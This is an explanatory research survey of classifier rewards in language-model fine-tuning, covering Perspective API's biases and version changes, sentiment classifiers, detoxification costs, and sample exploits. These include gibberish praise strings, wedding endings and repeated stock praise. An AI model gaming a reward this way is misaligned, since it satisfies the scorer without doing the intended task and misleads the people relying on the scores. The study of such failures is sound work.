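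The problem persisted after this early model. A TensorFlow tutorial on reducing this kind of bias in Perspective gives scores of 0.51 for "I am a lesbian" and 0.2 for "I am a man". Hartmann and colleagues report that later studies also found that Perspective disproportionately flags African-American English and reclaimed slurs. A policy trained to lower such a score can inherit the bias by avoiding these words and this dialect.

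### Context, length and scale

Perspective scores a short text without the surrounding conversation or any information about the speaker. The reply "Yes, all of them" is harmless after a question about which windows to close but vile after a question about which immigrants to shoot. One study on Jigsaw's list found that a significant subset of human labels could flip when annotators didn't see the context, although giving classifiers the context did not improve their performance. *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* found that annotators judged more samples toxic when they could see the context. Fine-tuning experiments have the same problem whenever the classifier scores the policy's continuation without the prompt.

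The service also scores only the first 501 characters, a limit missing from its published documentation. Hartmann and colleagues take this figure from a 2023 study of a cybercrime forum. The limit matters little for most of the experiments described so far, in which the policy writes at most 48 tokens, or roughly 200 characters. In a reply of several paragraphs, though, the policy could write anything after about the first 90 words without affecting its reward.

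The probability that a text with a given score is toxic depends on how common toxic texts are in the corpus. A classifier is calibrated if about 70 percent of the texts it scores at 0.7 belong to the class. Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half harmless, a mix far from that of any real corpus. If the scores were perfectly calibrated on that dataset, toxic texts would outnumber harmless ones by 7 to 3 among those scoring 0.7. In a corpus where only 5 percent of texts are toxic, there are 19 harmless texts for every toxic one, so the ratio would become 7 to 57 and the chance that a text scoring 0.7 is toxic would fall to 11 percent.

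If the reward is the classifier's log odds, the correction doesn't change the optimal policy, because it subtracts the same constant, ln 19 or about 2.94, from every score. But researchers who use Perspective normally take 1 minus its score, which is a probability. On that scale, the correction shrinks some differences between scores far more than others, so it would change the optimal policy.

Perspective's scores measure confidence that a text is toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. An easily recognised crude insult can therefore score higher than a veiled threat. Lowering a text's score makes it harder to recognise as toxic, which is only part of making it less harmful.

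### How often Perspective is wrong

On political speech, Perspective does badly. Gervais and colleagues, whose 2025 study Hartmann and colleagues cite, compared its scores with human judgments of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. They measured agreement with F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged tweets that people had also judged uncivil) and recall R (the share of uncivil tweets that were flagged):

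F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Perspective's best F1 at any threshold was 0.33 out of a possible 1. A program that flagged every tweet would have perfect recall, and its precision would equal the share of tweets that were uncivil. If that share were one in five, its F1 would also be 0.33. Part of the failure comes from using a toxicity score to measure incivility, which is a different concept. In *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) also found Perspective inadequate for measuring incivility in news.

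Other errors depend on language and region. Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, searched 73 million tweets from seven countries for words that were unusually common in tweets Perspective scored as toxic. They put each word into 33 template sentences and recorded how the score changed. "Madarchod, let it go!", which opens with an abusive Hindi word, scored 0.10, while the same sentence with the English equivalent scored 0.97. "You are a Tamilian!" scored 0.74, compared with 0.17 for "You are a Californian!"

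They also asked people in each country to rate the words. Indian raters found words that raised Perspective's scores, such as "muslim" and "feminist", no more offensive than words that left the scores unchanged. The pattern was less clear in Nigeria, where local raters found the score-raising words more offensive. Perspective's scores also depend on language, even when the meaning stays the same. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) found in *Toxic Bias* that moderators relying on Perspective would act on four times as many German tweets as English translations of the same tweets.

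The broadest comparison is an audit of five commercial services by Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*. They used four datasets, each balanced between harmful and harmless texts. Two of these emphasise implicit hate, which demeans a group through stereotypes or insinuation, often without slurs. The results for Perspective were:

| Dataset | Kind of text | Harmful texts missed | Harmless texts flagged | AUC |
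|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Long comments, explicit | 20.9% | 3.3% | 0.97 |
| HateXplain | Short posts, explicit | 20.6% | 42.3% | 0.70 |
| SBIC | Human-written, implicit | 55.0% | 21.8% | 0.74 |
| ToxiGen | Partly machine-written, implicit | 75.4% | 1.2% | 0.83 |

Perspective does best on Civil Comments, a dataset that Jigsaw itself published with toxicity labels. It missed three quarters of the hateful texts in ToxiGen, partly because of the threshold. It also flagged hardly any harmless texts there, and its AUC of 0.83 shows that the scores still separated hateful from harmless texts fairly well. A reward uses the score without a threshold, so the SBIC result is worse for training. A random hateful post in SBIC outscored a random harmless one only 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

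### Scores that changed without notice

Unlike a frozen classifier, Perspective could give the same text different scores at different times. Jigsaw retrained the model occasionally, partly to keep up with changing slurs and coded language. But users couldn't request an older version, and Jigsaw said it could not announce every update.

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) compares old and new toxicity scores for RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings from web pages that researchers use to test whether a model continues them with toxic text. The published scores dated from 2020 or earlier. When the team rescored the prompts in February 2023, about 10,000 had changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 had changed the other way. The paper reports a net fall of 49 percent in the number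 of toxic prompts, but the counts it gives fell from 21,744 to 11,676, which is 46 percent.

The changes also affected comparisons between language models. HELM, a benchmark from Stanford University, had scored the outputs of 37 models as each was added, so different models were scored with different versions of Perspective. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs in April 2023. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, which altered 24 positions in the ranking. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place. The models with the lowest toxicity kept roughly the same places.

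Research on detoxification is especially vulnerable to this problem because papers often copy the scores of earlier methods into their tables. One measure takes the highest toxicity score among 25 continuations of each prompt and averages it across prompts. For UDDIA, a method published only months before, rescoring lowered this average from 33.2 to 23.6 percent. A paper that copied the old figure but scored its own method's texts with the new version could have reported an improvement of almost ten points even if those texts were no less toxic than UDDIA's. Scores shifted by different amounts for different methods, so no single correction factor can fix the old tables.

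*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen et al., 2022) describes a multilingual network that Jigsaw fine-tuned on 38 million records. When the network launched in December 2021, it served ten newly added languages. English and the other existing languages stayed on earlier models, though Jigsaw planned to move them later. A researcher with English scores from 2022 therefore can't assume that this network produced them.

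### After the closure

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective will run until 31 December 2026 and that Jigsaw will not offer direct help moving to another tool. After that date, nobody will be able to repeat a training run that used Perspective as its reward, because each new run produces new texts that need scores. Researchers will also be unable to score a new method's output on the scale used in older papers.

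Hartmann and colleagues saved part of the record by collecting Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts, between May and August 2026. They released the scores with identifiers that link each one to its source. Researchers can use them to check claims about existing texts and to compare a new classifier with Perspective, but not to recover the scores that the 2020 version would have given. A laboratory could also train an imitation of Perspective on them, but it would be most reliable on texts resembling those in the 77 datasets, and text from a policy under training may not resemble them.

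Detoxify, which Korbak and colleagues used in their pretraining experiments, is the most widely used open alternative. Researchers can solve the versioning problem by downloading a fixed copy and using it to rerun an experiment years later. But Detoxify's developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's three public competitions, so it inherits Jigsaw's definition of toxicity and many of the same labels. According to its documentation, it tends to score profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent, and it may be biased against vulnerable minorities. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen.

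Higher accuracy on the same data wouldn't remove these inherited problems. Hanley and Durumeric (2025) released an open toxicity classifier that outperforms Perspective on the Civil Comments test set, but those labels also come from Jigsaw, so a better score means closer agreement with Jigsaw's annotators.

Guard models are safety classifiers built on language models, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma. They take a written policy as part of their input, so researchers can define violations themselves instead of relying on Jigsaw's definition. They can also read a reply together with the conversation before it. However, their scores depend on the policy's wording, so two laboratories using the same guard model can get different rewards for the same text because one of them reworded a sentence in the policy. Hartmann and colleagues point out that researchers document such prompts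 no more carefully than companies documented model versions. Version changes are still a problem with OpenAI's free moderation service, where the model behind the "latest" label can change.

### Sentiment classifiers

Sentiment looks easier to measure because reviewers supply the labels themselves. Film-review experiments often use one of two classifiers as the reward, both free to download from Hugging Face. The example code in Hugging Face's TRL library uses lvwerra/distilbert-imdb, and *Direct Preference Optimization* used siebert/sentiment-roberta-large-english.

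The first is DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, fine-tuned on IMDb film reviews. The standard IMDb dataset has 25,000 labelled reviews for training and 25,000 for testing. It counts reviews with seven or more stars out of ten as positive and those with four or fewer as negative, and excludes the rest. The classifier's model card reports 92.8 percent accuracy.

These labels lose information too. A star rating records what the reviewer thought of the film, which can differ from the tone of the text. An admiring review of a war film, for example, may consist mostly of death and grief. The dataset has no lukewarm reviews, so the classifier scores them on a scale from positive to negative without having been trained on any. The labels also apply to whole reviews, but in the IMDb sentiment task the classifier often scores a fragment of a few dozen words.

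The second classifier is a larger model, RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on 15 datasets that include film reviews, product reviews and tweets. Its model card reports an average accuracy of 93.2 percent on texts held out from those datasets, compared with 78.1 percent for a DistilBERT model trained only on sentences from film reviews. When the developers trained on 14 of the datasets and tested on the remaining one, accuracy fell by only about 3 points on average. This is good evidence that the classifier generalizes to new kinds of human writing, but the tests included no machine-written text.

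Negation is a known source of errors. A classifier that counts words from a list, like the logistic regression example earlier, would count "good" in "not good" as praise. Current networks handle that phrase but can fail on longer constructions. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this in 2020 with sentences that end by denying a bad expectation, such as "I expected it to be dull, but it wasn't". A BERT model fine-tuned on film-review sentences got 85 percent of these wrong, and a RoBERTa model got 7 percent wrong. When a neutral phrase separated the negation from a positive word, BERT failed 74 percent of the time and RoBERTa 30 percent. The larger of the two reward classifiers is therefore probably the safer choice, though neither network family is free of the problem.

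Sarcasm is even harder to classify. The film review "A triumph. I slept through all of it" contains one strongly positive word, and a reader needs to know that sleeping through a film is a bad sign to recognize that the review is negative. Star ratings label sarcastic reviews correctly, so a classifier trained on those ratings can still learn some common patterns of sarcasm.

Sentiment classifiers make a different kind of error on text other than reviews, because that text may not express an opinion. For example, a story in which a character wins a prize and then loses a friend has no star rating, but the classifier still returns a probability.

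### Accuracy on human text and on a policy's text

An accuracy figure is an average over a collection of texts, and accuracy can vary widely within that collection. Lees and colleagues cite a DistilBERT toxicity classifier that was right on 92.2 percent of Civil Comments overall but on only 56.0 percent of comments mentioning the demographic group where it did worst. Their own model narrowed this gap, with 94.2 percent overall and 82.6 percent for the group where it did worst. If a policy began to write mostly about the group a classifier handles worst, the classifier's accuracy on that output could approach the lower figure.

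Unfamiliar spellings can also lower accuracy. Lees and colleagues replaced letters in Civil Comments with readable substitutes, such as "4" or "@" for "a", as people do to get past moderation. Every classifier they tested got worse as the share of altered letters rose towards one half. Such text had been rare in the classifiers' training data, and fine-tuning their own model on it brought its AUC back to 0.86, which suggests that the model had mainly lacked examples.

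Training against a classifier is worse for its accuracy than an ordinary change of subject or spelling, because the classifier's score determines which texts become more common. The formula for the optimal policy multiplies each text's probability by exp(r/β), so the highest-scoring texts gain the most, even when their scores are wrong. Suppose half of a reference model's reviews are positive and the classifier gives them log odds of 3. Another 49 percent are negative and get log odds of −3, and the remaining 1 percent are negative but get log odds of 6. The classifier is 99 percent accurate on this model's output.

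| Reviews | Log odds | Reference model | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 3 | 50% | 71% | 11% |
| Negative, scored correctly | −3 | 49% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| Negative, scored as positive | 6 | 1% | 29% | 89% |

Accuracy falls to 71 percent on the optimal policy's output at β = 1 and to 11 percent at β = 0.5. If the misread reviews had scored 3, like the good ones, they would have made up only 2 percent of the output at β = 1. The scores the classifier gives its worst mistakes matter most, and accuracy doesn't measure them because a narrow error lowers it as much as an extreme one.

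Rewarding low toxicity makes toxic texts that the classifier misses more common and harmless texts that it flags rarer. If the reward is 1 minus Perspective's score, the Hindi insult gets a reward of 0.90 and the English one 0.03. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy would make the Hindi insult about 6,000 times more common relative to the English one than it was under the reference model. In practice, PPO can only reinforce texts that it samples, and a model that had seen little Hindi might never produce the insult during training.

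If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the probability of any one text can grow by a factor of at most exp(1/β), and the same limit applies to the share of misjudged texts. At β = 1, an error rate of 1 percent on the reference model's output can rise to at most 2.7 percent. At β = 0.1, the limit is above 100 percent, so it doesn't constrain the error rate.

Testing the classifier on the reference model's output is therefore better than testing it on human text, but it isn't enough. Peng and colleagues, for example, measured the agreement between their norm classifiers and people on text from before the reward training. To learn how accurate a classifier is on a trained policy's text, researchers have to collect human labels for samples from that policy, and label new samples if training continues.

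## How policies exploit a sentiment reward

An exploit is a way of writing that raises the reward without improving the target property. Policies trained on sentiment scores have found several, ranging from strings of unconnected words to fluent praise that ignores the prompt. The exploit a policy finds depends largely on how strongly the KL penalty keeps it close to the reference model.

### Word strings with near-perfect scores

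In one run of their simulated sentiment task, Ziegler and colleagues removed the KL penalty, and the policy stopped writing coherent English. It continued three unrelated novel excerpts with the same string, "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", in both printed samples for each. The score covered the excerpt as well as the continuation, and one excerpt was about a man who might have died in an exploding aircraft. The average score was still about +8.0 in log odds, equivalent to a 99.97 percent probability that the text was a positive review.

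The Amazon review classifier returns a probability for any input, whether or not it is a review. Its training data didn't determine a score for strings like this one, so the network extrapolated. Words such as "easily" and "instantly" often appear in praise for products, which may explain part of the score, but this is a guess.

Ziegler and colleagues also tried replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus, a reward for unpredictable output. They set a target of 30 nats over 24 tokens, or 1.25 nats per token, which is about the entropy of choosing among three or four equally likely tokens at each position. The continuations varied only among strings such as "Love this ride instantly tightly", mixed with the names Liam and Chloe and the fragment "prisingly". The average score was again about +8.0.

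Writing out the KL divergence shows why the bonus failed:

KL(π, ρ) = −H(π) − Σ π(y|x) log ρ(y|x)

H(π) is the policy's entropy, so the KL penalty already contains an entropy bonus. The remaining term penalizes the policy for writing text to which the reference model assigns low probability. Without that term, the penalty would only reward varied output, whether or not it was English.

A weak penalty is probably enough to outweigh the reward from such strings. Suppose the reference model gives the 24 tokens an average probability of 1 in 10,000. The whole string then has a log probability of about −221, so a policy that always writes it incurs a penalty of 221β. If the string raises the score by 8, this policy beats the untrained model only when β is below 0.036. A fluent sentence of praise that the reference model writes once in a million times incurs a penalty of only 13.8β, so the same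 gain in score outweighs the penalty at any β below 0.58. In this example, any β between 0.036 and 0.58 rules out the gibberish but still rewards stock praise.

Newer models still produce stray fragments. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to write stories, with a language model's grades as the reward instead of a sentiment classifier's scores. One story reads normally until the phrase "covered small-town oddities for", which is followed by a cluster of underscores and symbols. The paper describes this as reward hacking, its term for an exploit. It is hard to tell from one sample, though, whether the symbols raised the grade or the grader failed to penalise them. The same training increased the model's repetition score from 11.51 to 13.58.

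### Stories that end in weddings

A policy can also write fluent, grammatical text that always ends the same way. In the best-known example, OpenAI accidentally over-optimised a policy for positive sentiment, and it ended every story it had to continue at a wedding party. This case is a recollection reported on an online forum, not a published experiment, so details such as "every story" deserve some caution. According to the recollection, the transitions were generally reasonable, but at least once the policy ended the story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding.

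The explanation in the forum discussion is that the sentiment model was a weak predictor and was probably far more confident about weddings than about other happy events. A continuation with a wedding would then score highest however the story began. A reward for doing what a user asked would not favor the same reply every time, because the best reply depends on the request.

The optimal policy multiplies each text's probability under the reference model by exp(r/β), which easily produces this result. Suppose that after a typical opening the reference model ends one story in a thousand with a wedding and one in five with some other happy event.

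| Ending | Log odds | Reference model | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 | Optimum, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedding | 5 | 0.1% | 3% | 21% | 94% |
| Another happy event | 3 | 20% | 81% | 78% | 6% |
| Neither | 0 | 79.9% | 16% | 0.8% | under 0.1% |

At β = 1 the policy looks successful, with mostly happy endings of many kinds. At β = 0.25 nearly all of them are weddings, because a gap of 2 in log odds now multiplies the odds of a wedding over other happy endings by about 3,000. In this example the opening affects the result only through the reference model, so as the penalty weakens, weddings overtake other happy endings sooner for some openings than for others. If the story is about a submarine battle and a wedding is a thousand times less likely to begin with, this happens at a β of about 0.16 instead of 0.38.

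The formula also fits the smooth transitions. Two wedding stories with the same score keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference model, so a story that leads up to its wedding remains more likely than one that jumps to it. When an opening leaves no plausible gradual route to a wedding, the most probable way to reach one may be a section break, which is common in novels.

Ziegler and colleagues reported a similar accident, which makes the wedding story easier to believe. A coding error reversed the sign of their reward while training still kept the policy close to natural language. Their labellers were told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so after the error it earned the highest reward. The policy soon wrote only explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent. The reward came from human choices rather than a sentiment classifier, but in both cases the policy produced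 fluent text on the one theme with the most extreme score.

### Stock praise for films

The IMDb sentiment task, in which a model completes film reviews, provides better measurements. In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-2 on this task with a DistilBERT sentiment classifier as the reward. They used PPO and their own variant, NLPO, which limits each choice of token to the most likely ones under a recent copy of the policy. In *RRHF*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) repeated the task with a method that samples several completions, ranks them by score and trains the policy to make the better ones more likely. The RRHF runs below started from a GPT-2 already trained to imitate reviews and drew fresh samples from the policy during training.

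| Training | KL penalty | Sentiment score (0 to 1) | Perplexity | Word pairs used only once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.489 | 32.2 | 47,620 |
| PPO | Yes | 0.602 | 33.8 | 45,158 |
| PPO | No | 0.838 | 41.9 | 31,181 |
| NLPO | Yes | 0.611 | 33.8 | 46,294 |
| NLPO | No | 0.858 | 41.4 | 31,714 |
| RRHF | Yes | 0.635 | 32.1 | not reported |
| RRHF | No | 0.990 | 32.1 | not reported |

Removing the penalty raised the sentiment score far more than any change of algorithm did. With PPO, it also cut the number of word pairs that occur only once by about a third. NLPO's limit on tokens made little difference here, presumably because the limit is set by a copy of the policy that changes as the policy does.

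The samples show where the higher scores came from. Ramamurthy and colleagues gave their unpenalised PPO policy the start of a review of Ingmar Bergman's war film *Shame*. After one passable sentence, it wrote "Rating 4 out of 5 Great Movie! I highly recommend these movies!" and then repeated this with a rating of 5. Many online reviews end with a star rating, so the format is familiar to the reference model and a strong cue for the classifier. Another prompt summarised a thriller about a missing wife. Within a few words, the policy replaced this grim plot with a more cheerful subject, praising something called "A Very Merry Christmas" for "a wonderful soundtrack and wonderful characters".

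Yuan and colleagues found even less variety. Their unpenalised policy continued different reviews with "It's a great film and I highly recommend it to anyone", often twice in a row. One of those reviews had just complained that a character was awful. In another completion, the policy broke off in the middle of a person's name and switched to the praise.

The penalty reduces this behaviour but does not end it. With the penalty, NLPO continued a passage about Al Pacino's Shakespearean acting with "Highly recommend! One of my top ten films of all time. A must see!!" PPO with the penalty continued the *Shame* review with advice to buy the DVD.

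### Why perplexity can miss the problem

Perplexity doesn't always reveal that a policy is exploiting the reward. It rose when Ramamurthy and colleagues removed the penalty from PPO, but it didn't change in the RRHF runs, so Yuan and colleagues read through samples. They suggest that the stock sentence explains how a policy could combine an extremely high reward with ordinary perplexity. The sentence is fluent English, and its second occurrence is easy for a language model to predict.

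That explanation may be incomplete. All four RRHF runs that Yuan and colleagues report on this task have perplexities between 32.077 and 32.088, although their rewards range from 0.635 to 0.990. Policies that write such different text should differ more in perplexity. The measurement may have mostly reflected the prompts, which were longer than the completions and the same in every run.

*IDRF* has clearer evidence from 2026. Its policy is a masked diffusion model, which fills in hidden words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. When trained only to raise its one-star reward, the policy wrote text such as "Total junk this this trash is junk!!!!!", with "0 stars" and "never buy this" scattered through it. Of 1,000 samples, 906 ran to the 127-token limit without ending, while real one-star reviews averaged 32 tokens. Ending a review adds no reward, and a longer review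 has room for more insults.

| Text | Log-probability of one star | Perplexity | Samples that end | Variety of words (1 = no repeats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real one-star reviews | −0.950 | 53.3 | 100% | 0.95 |
| Reference model | −5.070 | 91.7 | 100% | 0.96 |
| Reward only | −0.008 | 76.9 | 9.4% | 0.72 |
| Reward with regularisation | −0.044 | 65.4 | 100% | 0.90 |

The repetitive text was more fluent than the reference model's text as measured by perplexity. The failure did show up in the word-variety measure and in the share of samples that end, both of which take little computation.

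Another warning was that the classifier rated the reward-only policy's output as much more typical of one-star reviews than real ones. The real reviews had a log-probability of −0.950, or a probability of 39 percent, while the policy's output had −0.008, or 99 percent. Even the regularised policy, whose reviews are readable complaints about broken zips and floppy hats, scored far above the real reviews. *IDRF* also measured the distance between each set of texts and the set of real one-star reviews. The regularised policy was much closer than the reward-only one, with a distance of 10.9 compared with 28.8, but still far from the real reviews. When real examples of the target class exist, their average score is a natural ceiling, and a policy that scores well above it is probably exaggerating.

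### Why one sentence wins

Yuan and colleagues' policy kept repeating one sentence of praise for a film, though many others would have been just as warm. A classifier scores each text separately, so the policy gets the same reward for the thousandth copy as for the first. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the usual measures of quality don't penalize repetition either, and can improve even if a model always gives the same response to a prompt. It also notes that researchers cannot simply raise β to restore variety, because that also keeps the policy close to the original model's faults.

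Like Korbak and colleagues, *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the loss of variety to maximising expected reward, and not only to faulty rewards. A small calculation shows how this can happen during training. In a simple policy with one adjustable number (a logit) for each text, the average training step changes that number in proportion to

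π(y)(r(y) − r̄)

where r̄ is the average reward. Suppose two texts both have a reward of 1 and currently make up 30 and 10 percent of the output, and everything else has a reward of 0. The average is 0.4, so the steps are proportional to 0.18 and 0.06. The commoner text pulls further ahead although it is no better, because the policy samples it more often.

The gibberish experiment fits this account. Without the entropy bonus, PPO settled on a single string, even though the policy trained with the bonus reached about +8.0 using a variety of strings. A small difference in score between the strings could also have pushed the policy toward one of them. A KL penalty counteracts this narrowing at the optimum, where equally scored texts keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference model.

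### What a sentiment score leaves out

A sentiment reward doesn't measure coherence, relevance or truth. If a coherent review and an incoherent one get the same score, only the KL penalty towards the reference model favours the coherent one. In their continuation tasks, Ziegler and colleagues deliberately asked people to judge only style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. They describe the penalty as an important part of the task's definition. Removing it therefore changes what the policy is supposed to do, as well as loosening a safety limit.

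Keeping the policy close to the reference model can only preserve qualities that the reference model has. Ramamurthy and colleagues had three people rate each completion for coherence and sentiment, using 100 completions from each source.

| Source of the completion | Coherence | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 4.13 | 3.01 |
| GPT-2 before reward training | 3.60 | 3.10 |
| PPO with penalty | 3.46 | 3.58 |
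| PPO without penalty | 3.16 | 4.36 |

The untrained GPT-2 was already half a point less coherent than the human reviewers, a larger gap than the 0.30 points PPO lost when the penalty was removed. A stronger reference model would have more coherence to lose. However, the raters agreed only weakly. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was below 0.2 for both PPO policies. The drop in coherence between the two policies was only narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.035).

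Truthfulness is the least protected quality of the text. The penalty favours a true statement over a false one only if the reference model assigns it a higher probability, and a small GPT-2 readily invents facts. The policy trained without a penalty generated text saying that its Christmas film was written by and starred "G. Scott Fitzgerald". An invented name like this has no obvious effect on the sentiment score, and a plausible one adds little to the penalty.

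Some loss of coherence comes from the task. The policy has to continue every review positively, even those that begin with complaints, and a reader may find the change of opinion odd however well it is written. A fair test would compare the policy with people asked to write positive endings for the same reviews. The human completions in the table are instead the reviewers' original endings, many of which were negative.

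### Classifier error and incomplete goals

A bad text can receive a high reward for two reasons. The classifier may misjudge the attribute, for example by scoring a negative review as positive. Or it may judge the attribute correctly, but the text lacks other qualities the researcher wanted. Researchers can distinguish these failures by asking people to judge the attribute alone.

The ratings from Ramamurthy and colleagues suggest that the goal was incomplete. People, like the classifier, found the unpenalised completions considerably more positive than the penalised ones (4.36 against 3.58). "Highly recommended" is positive, so a perfect sentiment classifier would also have rewarded it. The policy lost coherence, which the reward had never measured.

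Another of their experiments supports this reading. They trained the reward classifier on 2,000 labelled reviews instead of 20,000 and scored the resulting policies with the classifier trained on all 20,000. PPO reached 0.598 with 2,000 labels and 0.605 with 20,000, a difference well within the variation between runs. NLPO gained more from the extra labels, rising from 0.599 to 0.637, but this was still small compared with the gain of more than 0.2 from removing the penalty. The runs comparing the two classifiers all used the penalty, which kept the policy near ordinary reviews. A weak classifier might do more damage to a policy that was free to move further from them.

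The gibberish is mainly a classifier error. The classifier gave "sound flowed instantly easily" a 99.97 percent probability of being a favourable review, but a reader would find no clear sentiment in it. Labelled examples of such strings could correct the score, but no number of extra sentiment labels would train a classifier to penalise a change of subject.

Ziegler and colleagues' policy made a subtler error when they trained it to write fiction using the review classifier with the penalty in place. In a tense scene where a woman rises to face a man named Gunnar, it wrote "I love this. I love this whole room. I'm going to enjoy it." In a conversation about a local official, it had a character recommend rereading a story. The policy trained on human choices instead had Gunnar smile at the woman. The raters who preferred that policy were picking the happiest continuation, which suggests that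 the review classifier had learned a different idea of happiness from theirs, though awkward writing may also have put them off.

The wedding policy probably combined both failures. Weddings are happy, so they should score high, but scoring them far above every other happy event overstates the difference. Correcting the scores would make the endings more varied, but a story about a submarine could still end with an unrelated wedding. To keep the endings relevant, the reward would also have to measure relevance, or the penalty would have to be strong enough to preserve it.

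## What happens when toxicity scores are driven down

A policy can lower its toxicity score just by leaving things out, such as certain subjects, words or dialects. This is harder to spot than the weddings or stock praise produced by a policy trained for positive sentiment, because no single sample need look wrong. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) looked for this kind of damage with human raters as well as classifiers. They didn't use reinforcement learning, but many of their findings are relevant to toxicity rewards.

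### Three ways to lower the score

Welbl and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, started with a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on C4, a large collection of web pages. They tried three interventions:

- **Filtering the training data.** They removed every document that Perspective scored above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left only 22 percent of the documents.
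- **Filtering the output.** The program sampled up to four continuations and returned the first one that a BERT toxicity classifier scored below 0.01. If none did, it returned the lowest-scoring of the four.
- **Steering.** A small classifier read the model's internal activations as it wrote, and the program adjusted them at each token to lower the predicted toxicity. This method is called PPLM, for plug and play language models.

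The models were tested on RealToxicityPrompts, with 25 continuations of 20 tokens drawn for each prompt. The table gives the share of prompts for which Perspective scored at least one continuation above 0.5.

| Model | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87% | 44% |
| Training data filtered at 0.05 | 41% | 17% |
| Output filtered | 31% | 5% |
| Steering | 76% | 25% |
| All three | 8% | 1% |

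With scores this low, Welbl and colleagues doubted that further reductions would mean much, since the classifier itself makes mistakes. So they asked people.

### What the human raters found

For each setting, Welbl and colleagues prepared 300 continuations, and at least three raters judged whether each one added to the toxicity of its prompt. Because detoxified models rarely produce high-scoring text, the researchers oversampled it and then reweighted the results. The raters agreed moderately well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 on the standard model's text.

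Settings with lower average automatic toxicity scores from Perspective nearly always had lower human toxicity ratings too, so the interventions made the text less toxic to readers.

Among continuations that still scored above 0.75, raters found far fewer toxic ones than the scores implied, and the gap grew as the interventions became stronger. After strong interventions, most of these texts were false alarms. The evidence for all three interventions combined is thin, because only three sampled texts fell in the highest score band.

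These two results are compatible. Suppose 400 of a model's 10,000 continuations score above the threshold, 320 of them toxic and 80 false alarms. An intervention that removes 95 percent of the toxic ones and half of the false alarms leaves 16 toxic continuations and 40 false alarms. Flagged toxic text has fallen by a factor of 20, but 71 percent of the continuations still flagged are harmless.

Many of the remaining flagged texts mentioned minorities. Among the standard model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 4.1 percent contained the word "gay", compared with 0.7 percent of all its continuations. Among the flagged continuations from the model trained on the most strictly filtered data, 30.2 percent contained it. The share for "muslim" rose from 3.9 to 11.7 percent. These shares would also rise if other flagged texts became rarer, so the filtered model may not have used the words more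 often. As a rough check, one of the researchers read 50 continuations and judged 32 percent to be false alarms, 34 percent unclear and 34 percent toxic.

Other false alarms may be triggered by fragments of words. Welbl and colleagues print seven high-scoring continuations from a model with filtered training data and filtered output, including a description of a Belgian-style ale (0.90) and an advertisement for double bass lessons (0.95). Five of the seven contain "spiciness", "spiciest", "spiccato" or the species name "spiculatus", all of which begin with a four-letter slur for Hispanic people. Seven examples are too few to establish that Perspective was reacting to those letters.

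The rank correlation between Perspective's scores and human ratings also fell, from 0.49 for the standard model to 0.30 with strictly filtered training data and 0.17 when the output was filtered too. But adding steering brought it back to 0.49, so stronger intervention did not always weaken the correlation.

### The cost for minority topics and dialects

Welbl and colleagues measured how the interventions affected the model's loss on human-written text. Loss is the average of −log p per token, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. The strictest data filter raised the loss from 2.30 to 2.47 on the least toxic documents and from 2.62 to 3.52 on the most toxic ones. The filter was partly meant to raise loss on toxic text, but the increase on the least toxic documents is a side effect. Overall, the filtered model predicted text about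 as well as a standard model less than a third its size, with 417 million parameters. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting words from a long context, the filtered model's accuracy fell from 50.1 to 34.9 percent, below the smaller model's 41.9.

Raters would have missed most of this, because they found the detoxified models' text about as comprehensible, grammatical and consistent with the prompt as the standard model's, with differences of at most 4 percentage points.

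The losses also rose unevenly across groups. The standard model had nearly equal losses on Wikipedia sentences about female actors (3.414) and male actors (3.412), but filtering its training data raised the loss more on the sentences about women. Its loss was lower on sentences about Hispanic Americans (3.46) than on those about European Americans (3.68), yet the loss on sentences about Hispanic Americans rose the most of any ethnic group. Welbl and colleagues plot these increases but don't give their exact values.

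Filtering widened an existing gap between dialects. The standard model's loss was already higher on tweets in African-American English (5.53) than on tweets in what linguists call White-aligned English (4.77). The difference of 0.76 means that the average token in the African-American English tweets was about half as probable (e^−0.76 = 0.47).

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, reached the same conclusion with GPT-2 medium and four detoxification methods, again without reinforcement learning. They report perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, on human-written tweets. Steering with PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on non-toxic tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities, equivalent to loss increases of 0.74 and 1.46.

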